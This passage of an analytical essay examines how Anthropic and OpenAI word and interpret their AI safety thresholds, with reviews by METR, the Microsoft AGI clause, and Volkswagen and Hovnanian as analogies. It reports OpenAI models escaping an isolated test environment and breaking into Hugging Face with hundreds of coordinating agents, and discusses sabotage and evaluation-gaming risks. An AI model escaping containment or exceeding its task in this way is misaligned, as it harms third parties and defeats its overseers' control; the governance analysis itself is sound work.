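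pace relative to baseline = log(yearly scaleup) / log(9)

On this scale, an 18-fold scaleup in a year is only about 1.3 times the normal pace. If algorithms improved 9-fold in a year instead of 3-fold while computing power grew normally, the scaleup would be 27-fold, or 1.5 times the normal pace. To reach the 81-fold scaleup the threshold requires, with computing power still growing normally, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year, which is three years' normal progress.

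In April, Anthropic clarified that version 3.0 meant doubling aggregate progress, though readers could have taken it to mean doubling "the productivity of researchers". Suppose that AI doubles what each researcher gets done, and that this makes algorithms improve one and a half times as fast (an invented figure). The yearly scaleup would then be about 15.6, or 1.25 times the normal pace. A company in this position would meet the threshold on the productivity reading but fall well short on the aggregate reading.

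Anthropic said that the clarification did not significantly change the policy's substance. That is fair, since version 3.0 used the phrase "AI progress" and the productivity reading was less natural. The change removed an ambiguity that would have made the trigger impossible to apply consistently, although the trigger is now harder to meet than it would be under the productivity reading.

### A steady pace that would have been slower

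Under the July revision, the company has not crossed the threshold if progress is constant or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic chose this rule because the trend might continue, with AI making up for a slowdown that has other causes. The table shows how the doubling condition now works, using invented figures in which 1 is the fastest past pace without AI.

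| Situation | Pace without AI today | Actual pace | Double the pace without AI? | Double the past pace? | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles a steady trend | 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI makes up for a slowdown | 0.5 | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Extra computing power does half the work | 1.5 | 2 | No | Yes | No |

This changed what the threshold was meant to measure. The second row describes a company that owes half its progress to AI, which would meet a threshold based on how much AI contributes to research. Anthropic now writes that the threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" and that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

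The new definition fits the concern that dangers will arrive too fast, since a steady pace of progress leaves about as much time to prepare as before. It fits less well with the concern that people will lose control of research carried out by AI systems. A model in the second row would have as many chances to sabotage its successor as a model in the first. Yet some of the measures Anthropic plans for this threshold address that danger, such as logging all critical development work and checking the logs for concerning behaviour by AI systems. The policy's separate threshold for misaligned systems also partly covers it, but triggers a weaker response.

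The revision also did not make the threshold easier to measure. A developer can roughly observe the actual pace but can only guess what it would have been without AI. Version 3.4 requires both comparisons, so the developer still has to make that guess.

The first comparison also makes it redundant to require that AI be plausibly responsible for the doubling. If progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI, AI is responsible by definition. The word "plausible" suggests that the drafters wanted a looser link between AI and the speed-up than the first comparison allows.

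### Asking the staff

Anthropic made its last decision under the old lower level in February 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6. The model had saturated the company's tests of research ability, so Anthropic surveyed 16 staff members. The lowest answer they could choose was "below 50%". Five of them first gave a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them again. The company concluded that the model did not cross the threshold.

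Going back to people with surprising answers is a reasonable way to find misunderstandings, but anyone who had misread the question in the other direction kept their original answer, so the corrections could only move the result one way. The answer options were also too coarse to distinguish an estimate of 45 per cent from one of 1 per cent. If these estimates were probabilities, treating everything below half as a "no" implies that a false alarm would be as bad as a miss, which is an odd assumption for a catastrophic risk.

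Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model. The report on Opus 4.6 therefore fulfilled much of what the threshold would have required, even though Anthropic had not found that the model had crossed it. Anthropic replaced the threshold two weeks after publishing that report.

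METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's wider argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. The small sample is a weakness because, if one in ten research staff thought the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them 19 per cent of the time.

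METR's more important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it. METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Most of that evidence could exist only after release, so it vindicated Anthropic's decision but could not have informed it. A trigger that governs release has to rely on what people know beforehand.

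In the survey for Claude Mythos Preview that spring, one of 18 staff thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for a junior researcher. This result was again hard to interpret, because that person may have been mistaken or may have worked in the one area where the model was good enough. The survey also no longer matched the policy, whose threshold by then concerned the pace of aggregate progress. The finding ultimately rested on a company officer's qualitative judgement.

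### A factor of just under two

Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each covers all of the company's public models and some internal ones. It must state how much risk remains after safeguards, whether the company believes it has crossed any threshold, and why the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. If the company's case relies heavily on rivals' models being dangerous too, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that oversees the company) must also approve.

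A duty to publish reports on a fixed schedule does not depend on measuring an AI property, and anyone can see whether a report is late. This improves on a system in which the most informative documents appeared only if the company decided that a model had crossed a threshold. But publishing a report does not oblige anyone to stop anything.

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low". A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic was less confident in this estimate than before because its best task-based tests were saturated. The question was now whether the pace of progress had doubled. According to Zinner, Anthropic told the public that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*,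 reports that it gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR read the private version and calculated that one of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

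"Less than 2" therefore accurately summarized Anthropic's best guess but left out how uncertain that guess was. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so the burden of proof decided the outcome. Anthropic's 2025 policy set a rule-out standard, whereas under version 3.4 the company considers the threshold met "if we determine" that the conditions hold. The word "plausible" lowers the burden for the cause of the doubling, but not for the doubling itself. Under the 2025 rule, the August evidence would probably have been enough to meet the threshold. This reversal of the burden of proof is among the most important changes to the trigger, and it is easy to overlook because it doesn't change the definition of the property.

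METR then estimated the pace itself, with staff who worked inside the company until late October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures, which come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Estimate | Times the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
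| The same, under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The cut-off of 2 lies inside the interval. If one reads the interval loosely as a range of probabilities, with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale above the central estimate, the true figure has about a 40 per cent chance of being above 2. That is much too high to rule out the doubling, but slightly too low to call it likely.

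The measured pace also depends on which models are counted and on the baseline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an estimate in one of Anthropic's system cards rose from about 1.7 to METR's 1.9 when recent internal models were added. If a company had to count only released models, it could lower its measured pace by keeping its best ones in-house. Anterola and colleagues got a higher figure for Mythos Preview by using an older baseline and a much shorter recent period.

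The condition requires progress to be double what it would have been without AI. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18. The actual pace is then about 1.6 times that, which is less than double. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, nevertheless concluded from METR's work that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, summarised the condition as twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Careful readers could disagree about whether the same figures meet the condition, depending on how much weight they give to its wording about progress without AI, which cannot be observed.

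Outsiders cannot resolve the disagreement because they have not seen most of the evidence. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That worry is sensible for this subject, but it makes the public least likely to see the evidence that matters most for the trigger.

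### Met by expectation

Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and its next statements appeared in its prospectus. Zinner compares three versions of one paragraph.

| Filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October 2026 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
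| 10 November | It had determined that it had met the threshold |

Anthropic based the determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated that Anthropic did not think that model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". That statement is compatible with the determination, which concerned a trend rather than a particular model.

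When evidence arrives late, it is good drafting to let a forecast meet a trigger. Benchmark scores show how fast research was going when people built the models, which may be months earlier, so a company that waits for them will always act late. But a forecast is harder to check than a score. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when, and its forecasts are among the material it redacted from METR's assessment.

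The policy also leaves it unclear whether Anthropic must now obtain an outside review. Under version 3.4, an outside expert must review any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model, and a model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses this threshold. But Anthropic made its determination without concluding that any existing model does. METR had reviewed the August report anyway, so the ambiguity has done little harm so far. If a trend can set off a trigger, the drafter should attach the resulting duties to the company as well as to particular models.

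The other planned measures do not depend on that definition. They include ambitious security research, logging of all critical development work, systematic tests of the models' alignment, and an internal team that finds more jailbreaks than outside bounty hunters do. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met its jailbreak goal on 6 October, almost three months early, although that goal covered only the classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. The company had begun some of the required work before it declared the threshold met, which is what an early promise is supposed to encourage. None of the measures requires Anthropic to slow down, and it told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

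### The promise to write the next tests in advance

Anthropic once promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. It dropped the promise in March 2025, less than two months before it released its first model under level 3. It said it did so because dangerous capabilities do not come grouped in levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

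Anthropic's reason explains why it would abandon the levels, but not why it would drop its promise to write tests in advance. It could have kept that promise separately for each threshold. Without it, Anthropic had to fall back on a survey of 16 people when Opus 4.6 saturated the existing tests for the research threshold. But perhaps nobody knew how to write a harder test, and a promise to produce one could have led to a bad test that met the deadline. Anthropic could have avoided that by promising to publish a plan for replacing each test before models saturated it.

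### The promise to pause

Anthropic described its 2025 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The commitment did not depend on what rivals did. Version 3.0 replaced this commitment with plans for Anthropic itself and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone.

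Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. Karnofsky allowed for escape clauses that deal with this collective-action problem. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had one, in which the company warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

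That history weakens the case for the change. Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it could have kept the promise and used the clause when that situation arose. To use the clause, Anthropic would have had to state publicly that rivals' conduct had made a pause pointless, and outsiders could have challenged that statement. With the promise removed, Anthropic no longer has to make it.

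The counterargument is that a company misleads people if it leaves in place a promise it expects to break. Governments might rely on a pause that would never come. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, takes this view on balance, preferring honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It also warns that other developers might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

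A narrower commitment to delay remains in an appendix. It applies in two situations, once Anthropic has a highly capable model or, in the first, is about to have one:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
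- **Every competitor is careful.** If it has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match their precautions.

Most plausible futures fall between the two, with several developers close together and at least one whose precautions are weak or unknown. Suppose there are four competitors, each with an independent 70 per cent chance of being able to supply strong evidence of safety. The chance that all four could is 24 per cent. The burden of proof also works against delay, because neither commitment applies when information about rivals is missing, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information to decide. In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing, which doesn't oblige it to pause.

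This change relaxed a duty. Compliance with the old promise was hard to measure because nobody could say exactly what risk was acceptable. The new text does not fix that problem, and it adds a second set of conditions about other companies' models, which Anthropic can observe less well than its own.

### Were the changes quiet?

Critics tend to treat the revisions as a single retreat. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), a report on a researcher who quit Anthropic over the race to build self-improving AI, says the company removed its pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart, accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges".

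"Weakened" accurately describes the changes to the pause, the advance tests and the burden of proof, but not the April clarification or the regular Risk Reports. The July revision is harder to classify. Anthropic had a coherent reason for excluding a steady pace, but the new wording took effect a week before the assessment date for the August report, when Anthropic's estimate was close to the cut-off. Nothing public shows that the estimate influenced the wording. A company could avoid suspicion of such influence by applying both the old and new definitions for one reporting period and publishing both results.

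The criticism that Anthropic changed its policy quietly is mostly unfair. Anthropic keeps every version online, and the current one ends with a dated list of changes and the reasons for most of them. For several versions, the company also published a copy with the changes marked. Without this record, critics would find it much harder to show what the company had given up.

However, the record has weaknesses. Anthropic's web page for policy updates describes the March 2025 revision as adding a commitment to reconsider its thresholds. That commitment replaced a promise about advance tests, but the promise is mentioned only in the change log inside the policy document. In November, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page that it had met its threshold for automated research, so readers had to learn this from an amended prospectus.

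## Disputes over wording at OpenAI

Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated research several times before declaring the threshold met. OpenAI kept the same safety framework from April 2025 until at least the summer of 2026, so its critics argued about what the existing wording meant. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft raised a similar problem, but Microsoft had money at stake and could insist on changes.

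### What the framework required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The disputes concerned the clauses below. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw unknown to the software's makers. Misalignment safeguards protect against harmful actions by the model itself, not misuse by its users.

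| Clause | Wording |
|---|---|
| High cyber: threshold | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" |
| High cyber: risk | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models that could bypass technical safeguards "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks" |
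| High cyber: requirement | OpenAI must have misalignment safeguards of a "High standard", which an appendix illustrates, "for large-scale internal deployment" |
| Critical cyber: first route | Without human help, the model can produce working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels", and can do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Critical cyber: second route | The model can devise and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", given only a "high level desired goal" |
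| Critical cyber: requirement | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard" |
| Long-range autonomy | The model can carry out enough steps for a High-level attack "without being directed by a human" |

OpenAI puts long-range autonomy among its "Research Categories", which need more study or might weaken other safeguards, rather than among its three main areas. The company's leadership appoints an internal group that advises on whether a model has crossed a threshold. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, which a board committee can review and the board can reverse.

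An early commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High cyber threshold "pretty vague" and the Critical one "extremely high". In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties, but wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, after both disputes had begun, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

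### GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 and treated it as High for cybersecurity because the company could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating required misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

OpenAI had written in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had "recently realized" its wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every model rated High for cybersecurity needed these safeguards for internal use. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, as replying,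 "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's description of the risk, but the requirement next to that description includes only one limit, "large-scale internal deployment", and does not mention autonomy.

OpenAI's best argument is that a requirement should be read in light of its purpose. Of the High cyber clauses, only the one beginning "In conjunction with" describes a danger that clearly comes from the model itself. For biology and chemistry, the framework describes only misuse, and the High threshold does not require misalignment safeguards. It is therefore reasonable to think the drafters had autonomous models in mind.

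Two other passages weaken this argument. For models with long-range autonomy, the framework already suggests a misalignment report if the model is also High or Critical in any main area. If the cyber requirement also depended on long-range autonomy, it would add little, although the framework calls the report only a "potential response". More importantly, the appendix on misalignment safeguards lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims a developer can use to show that the risk is low enough. The suggested evidence is a test showing that the model cannot act autonomously. So the framework did allow OpenAI to rely on a lack of autonomy, but the company had to demonstrate it.

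| Role of autonomy | Who has to resolve the doubt | Result for GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of it is one way to satisfy the duty (the appendix) | OpenAI, by testing | Duty probably unmet |
| The duty applies only if evidence shows autonomy (OpenAI's reading) | Whoever believes the model is autonomous | No duty |
| The duty applies unless OpenAI can rule autonomy out | OpenAI | Duty probably applies |

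In the same document, OpenAI used the rule-out approach for cyber capability but wrote that it did "not yet have evidence" of autonomy. When in doubt, it therefore assumed that the model had the cyber capability but lacked the autonomy one, although the two properties are closely related.

It also provided little evidence that the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it did "not currently have robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and relied on stand-in tests such as TerminalBench. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy on these tests and that internal experts agreed. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

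Other results in the system card are mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for the previous coding model, and OpenAI took this to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". But an attack counted as completed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so a model that succeeded only 5 per cent of the time would have a 56 per cent chance of passing. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw GPT-5.3-Codex still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. In tests by the security company Irregular, however, the model sometimes gave up or asked for hints against instructions, and the testers had to restart it. It solved none of Irregular's challenges in planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

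The model may therefore have lacked long-range autonomy, but OpenAI had not shown this. The two definitions also overlap. A model can count as High because it automates whole cyber operations, and it has long-range autonomy if it can carry out a High-level attack without human direction. The main difference is that long-range autonomy includes tricking people when an attack requires it. OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model could automate whole operations, so it had little reason to be confident that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

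OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model and believed the results suggested the model had a low propensity for misalignment. But it conceded that this monitoring, which reviewed actions only after they happened, would not be enough for a formal report on internal deployment risks. I think the critics interpreted the requirement better. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing its interpretation in the system card, though it could have amended the framework before releasing the model.

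The dispute could have legal consequences because California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks. The state attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which carried out most of the attack, was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the company did not discover the breach until a week later.

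Critics argued that the models had reached the Critical level and that OpenAI therefore had to halt their development. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reports that Calvin and the founder of the Midas Project, Tyler Johnston, both thought the wording suggested this. OpenAI did not answer specific questions about the level but promised a technical report.

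The first route to Critical contains several phrases that people could read narrowly or broadly:

| Phrase | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| "of all severity levels" | Includes the gravest flaws, such as those that give full control of an operating system | Flaws of any severity |
| "many" | Many separate products or organisations | Several, or one product that many organisations use |
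| "hardened" | Protected to an exceptional standard | Protected by ordinary professional defences |
| "critical systems" | Power grids, hospitals or weapons | Any system whose failure would do widespread harm |

Johnston acknowledged the uncertainty about severity and suggested that the threshold might require deeper control of a computer than the breach had demonstrated. The word "all" probably means that the model's abilities must extend to the gravest flaws. Read literally, it would exclude a model that could exploit only the gravest flaws, which would be absurd.

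The threshold concerns what a model can do, so a developer can conclude that a model meets the "many" requirement before it has attacked many victims. But one breach is a small sample, and the defences at one company may have been unusually weak. "Critical systems" is harder to satisfy, since a website that hosts AI models is important to developers but less critical than a power grid. It is hard for OpenAI to argue that Hugging Face's systems were not "hardened", because OpenAI wrote in its August technical report that agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments".

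The second route fits the breach better because it does not mention severity, the number of systems or critical infrastructure. The models attacked a hardened target without anyone telling them to, while pursuing a goal from an ordinary test. The remaining question is whether their strategy was "novel". They used exposed passwords, which is an old method, but they also exploited previously unknown software flaws and coordinated through an improvised message board.

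The wording also does not settle whether the threshold covers what many copies of a model can do together. It refers to what "a model" can do, but Forlini reports that independent investigators found about 700 agents took part in the attack, each a running copy of a model with access to tools. A company could argue that one copy might have failed. However, OpenAI also committed in its framework to test models with the best available scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and organise its work. It would be odd to ignore an ability because the copies had found their own way to cooperate. I think the prototype probably reached Critical by the second route, and OpenAI certainly had grounds to say that it could not rule this out.

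### OpenAI's classification

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High and could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an upcoming model that had not taken part in the Hugging Face breach. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) called Astra the first model OpenAI was designating Critical. This implies that OpenAI had not given the prototype that rating, but neither announcement explains why.

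OpenAI had nevertheless stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July. It had done roughly what it would have had to do under the Critical requirement, without acknowledging that the requirement applied. The decision reduced the danger, but outsiders could not tell from it how OpenAI would apply the same wording to another model.

OpenAI's treatment of Astra gives a better idea of how it reads the threshold. In tests by experts, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks, gaining full control of the operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, which it summarised as the ability to exploit flaws "across many well-protected systems". This is a sensible reading of "many", since very many computers run the same browsers and operating systems, but it is closer to the broad reading than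 the narrow one. Critics can now ask the company to apply the same reading to other models.

The requirement to halt development was also open to interpretation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in one kind of training on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and paused other work with Astra until it met stricter security requirements. Some training and testing of Astra continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before announcing the Critical designation.

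Whether this satisfied the requirement depends partly on the word "specified". Read literally, the requirement lets the halt end once OpenAI has specified its standards, even if it does not yet meet them. But elsewhere the framework requires adequate safeguards throughout the development of a Critical model. OpenAI wrote that the new requirements were in place before the large run restarted, and it had accepted substantial burdens, including monitoring that added roughly 20 per cent to the computation being monitored.

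But in 2025 OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. The framework's detailed security controls and example safeguards were for High models. On 18 August OpenAI was still promising the update, and on 1 September it quoted the old definition when declaring that Astra met the threshold. Its announcements listed many new protections, but outsiders had no previously published Critical standard to compare them with.

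The breach also revived the February dispute. Johnston told Nolan that a model that had operated independently for days clearly had long-range autonomy, so under OpenAI's own reading, it now needed misalignment safeguards. The company could reply that a cybersecurity test is not "large-scale internal deployment". Under that interpretation, hundreds of agents could work together inside the company without triggering the requirement, as long as they were being tested.

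No regulator appears to have ruled publicly on any of these phrases. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Europe's reporting rules might not cover the prototype.

### Microsoft's contract and artificial general intelligence

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft contained a trigger based on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft, which began investing in 2019, had a licence only to technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, because it could then withhold its most valuable technology from Microsoft.

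The definition left the board to decide how to count kinds of work, whether a system had to do the work cheaply, and whether "outperform" meant better than an average worker or better than an expert.

In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a financial test for AGI. Under this test, OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Wired later reported that this was an additional test and that Microsoft had to approve any finding that OpenAI had met it.

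Profit is easier to measure than general intelligence, though a system's ability to generate future profits still has to be forecast. But profit is a poor proxy for AGI. A popular but narrow product could eventually earn $100 billion, while a system that could do almost any job might lose money because of competition or high running costs. Still, the figure fit the investors' concern about getting their return before their rights ended.

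In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They did not announce a new definition or say who would choose the panel. They also made the declaration less important by extending Microsoft's rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would still end once the panel verified AGI. In April 2026 the companies agreed that OpenAI's payments would instead run until 2030, regardless of its technical progress, subject to a total cap.

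| Date | Condition | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | The charter's definition of AGI | OpenAI's board |
| 2023, as reported | Also the ability to earn about $100 billion | OpenAI, with Microsoft's approval |
| October 2025 | AGI, with no new definition announced | OpenAI, then an expert panel |
| April 2026, for payments | A fixed date and a cap | Nobody needs to judge |

OpenAI and Microsoft never needed to agree on what AGI is. They first added a financial measure, then had an outside party decide whether AGI had been reached, and finally made the payments independent of AGI. Microsoft could push for these changes because a declaration of AGI would have cost it money and OpenAI needed its agreement. Nobody has comparable bargaining power over the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI can revise alone even though other people bear much of the risk.

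### Interpretation after the event

In both disputes over the framework, OpenAI decided what its wording required when it already had a model that might meet the condition. The original Microsoft clause gave OpenAI's board a similar power, but the companies changed the contract before the board used it.

The strongest defence of OpenAI is that any text about a new technology has to be interpreted. OpenAI's drafters could hardly have foreseen in 2025 that hundreds of agents would attack a company together, and more exact wording might have missed the case. Judges also interpret laws after the events they rule on. OpenAI did not always choose the reading that suited it. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence, and it delayed work on Astra before concluding that the model was Critical.

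This defence shows that interpretation is necessary, but judges do not normally decide cases in which they are a party. Courts sometimes read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and a safety framework could adopt the same principle: "If a requirement has two reasonable readings, the stricter one applies until the company publishes an amendment." Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to apply misalignment safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex or openly weaken the requirement before using the model widely inside the company. The rule might encourage companies to promise less, but readers would know what the companies had promised.

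Drafters can also include examples of cases that would or would not meet a threshold. OpenAI could have stated in advance whether a model would be Critical if its copies jointly broke into one well-defended company. That example would have answered the main question about the Hugging Face breach, though it would not cover every later incident.

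## Five thresholds outside AI

Regulators, financiers and governments have been writing triggers for much longer than AI companies have. Some of these triggers depended on states that nobody can observe directly, and others on tests or events that an interested party could influence. Four of the five cases below went wrong in different ways, while the fifth made a disputed property usable in law.

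### Volkswagen's diesel software

US law limits the nitrogen oxides that a new car may emit. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relies on tests in which the car follows a fixed, published sequence of speeds on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets it run at speed while standing still. The law also bans "defeat devices", which sense conditions such as speed or temperature and weaken the emission controls in normal driving. There are exceptions, such as for protecting the engine. Manufacturers must disclose and justify every device that adjusts the controls in response to such conditions.

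In 2006 Volkswagen's managers realised they could not build a diesel engine that would both meet the coming emissions limits and attract enough American buyers. According to a US Department of Justice statement of facts, which Volkswagen accepted as part of its guilty plea, engineers instead wrote software that detected the published test and turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road, the software reduced the controls, and emissions rose to as much as 35 times the limit. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the figure at up to 40 times and the number of cars sold in the United States at about 590,000. The software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, according to the agency's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

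The software sometimes misclassified ordinary driving as a laboratory test. In about 2012 parts began to fail in some customers' cars, and engineers suspected that these cars had stayed in test mode, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software to start cars in road mode and to check whether the steering wheel moved, since drivers don't steer during a dynamometer test. These changes also made the software more accurate at detecting the tests it was cheating on.

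In March 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published on-road emissions measurements that exposed the discrepancy. They did not need to know how the software worked. The US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes how Volkswagen staff then gave regulators false explanations for more than 18 months. Besides the $4.3 billion in penalties, the company agreed to settlements worth $15.7 billion over the cars. It also had to test its cars in use, with the same type of portable equipment the researchers had used.

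The emission limit was exact, but its fixed, public test made it easy to evade. The ban on defeat devices was more robust because it covered differences between how a car performed in the test and on the road. A trigger for AI could likewise require an investigation whenever a model behaves much worse in use than in tests, even if nobody can show that the model has evaluation awareness.

### Hovnanian's arranged default

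A credit default swap works like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer makes regular payments, and the seller compensates the buyer if the company defaults. For swaps on Hovnanian, an American homebuilder, a missed debt payment of at least $1 million counted as a default once any grace period had passed.

The investment firm GSO Capital Partners had bought swaps on Hovnanian and would profit from a default. Solus Alternative Asset Management had sold such swaps and would lose. Solus Alternative Asset Management's *Complaint* (2018) alleges that GSO offered Hovnanian cheap loans in return for a deliberate default, although the company had nearly half a billion dollars in cash. Under the deal, a Hovnanian subsidiary would acquire $26 million of the company's 8 per cent notes, and Hovnanian would promise not to pay it interest. The half-yearly payment was

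$26 million × 0.08 / 2 = $1.04 million

which was just enough to meet the condition. With less than $25 million of notes, the missed payment would have been too small. No outside lender would have missed any interest.

GSO also had to make the default profitable. The payout on a swap depends on how far the company's cheapest bond has fallen below its face value, and Hovnanian's bonds were trading close to full value. Solus alleges that the deal therefore included a new 22-year bond with an unattractive interest rate of 5 per cent. Analysts expected it to trade at no more than 50 cents on the dollar. At that price, $100 million of swaps would have paid at least $50 million instead of almost nothing.

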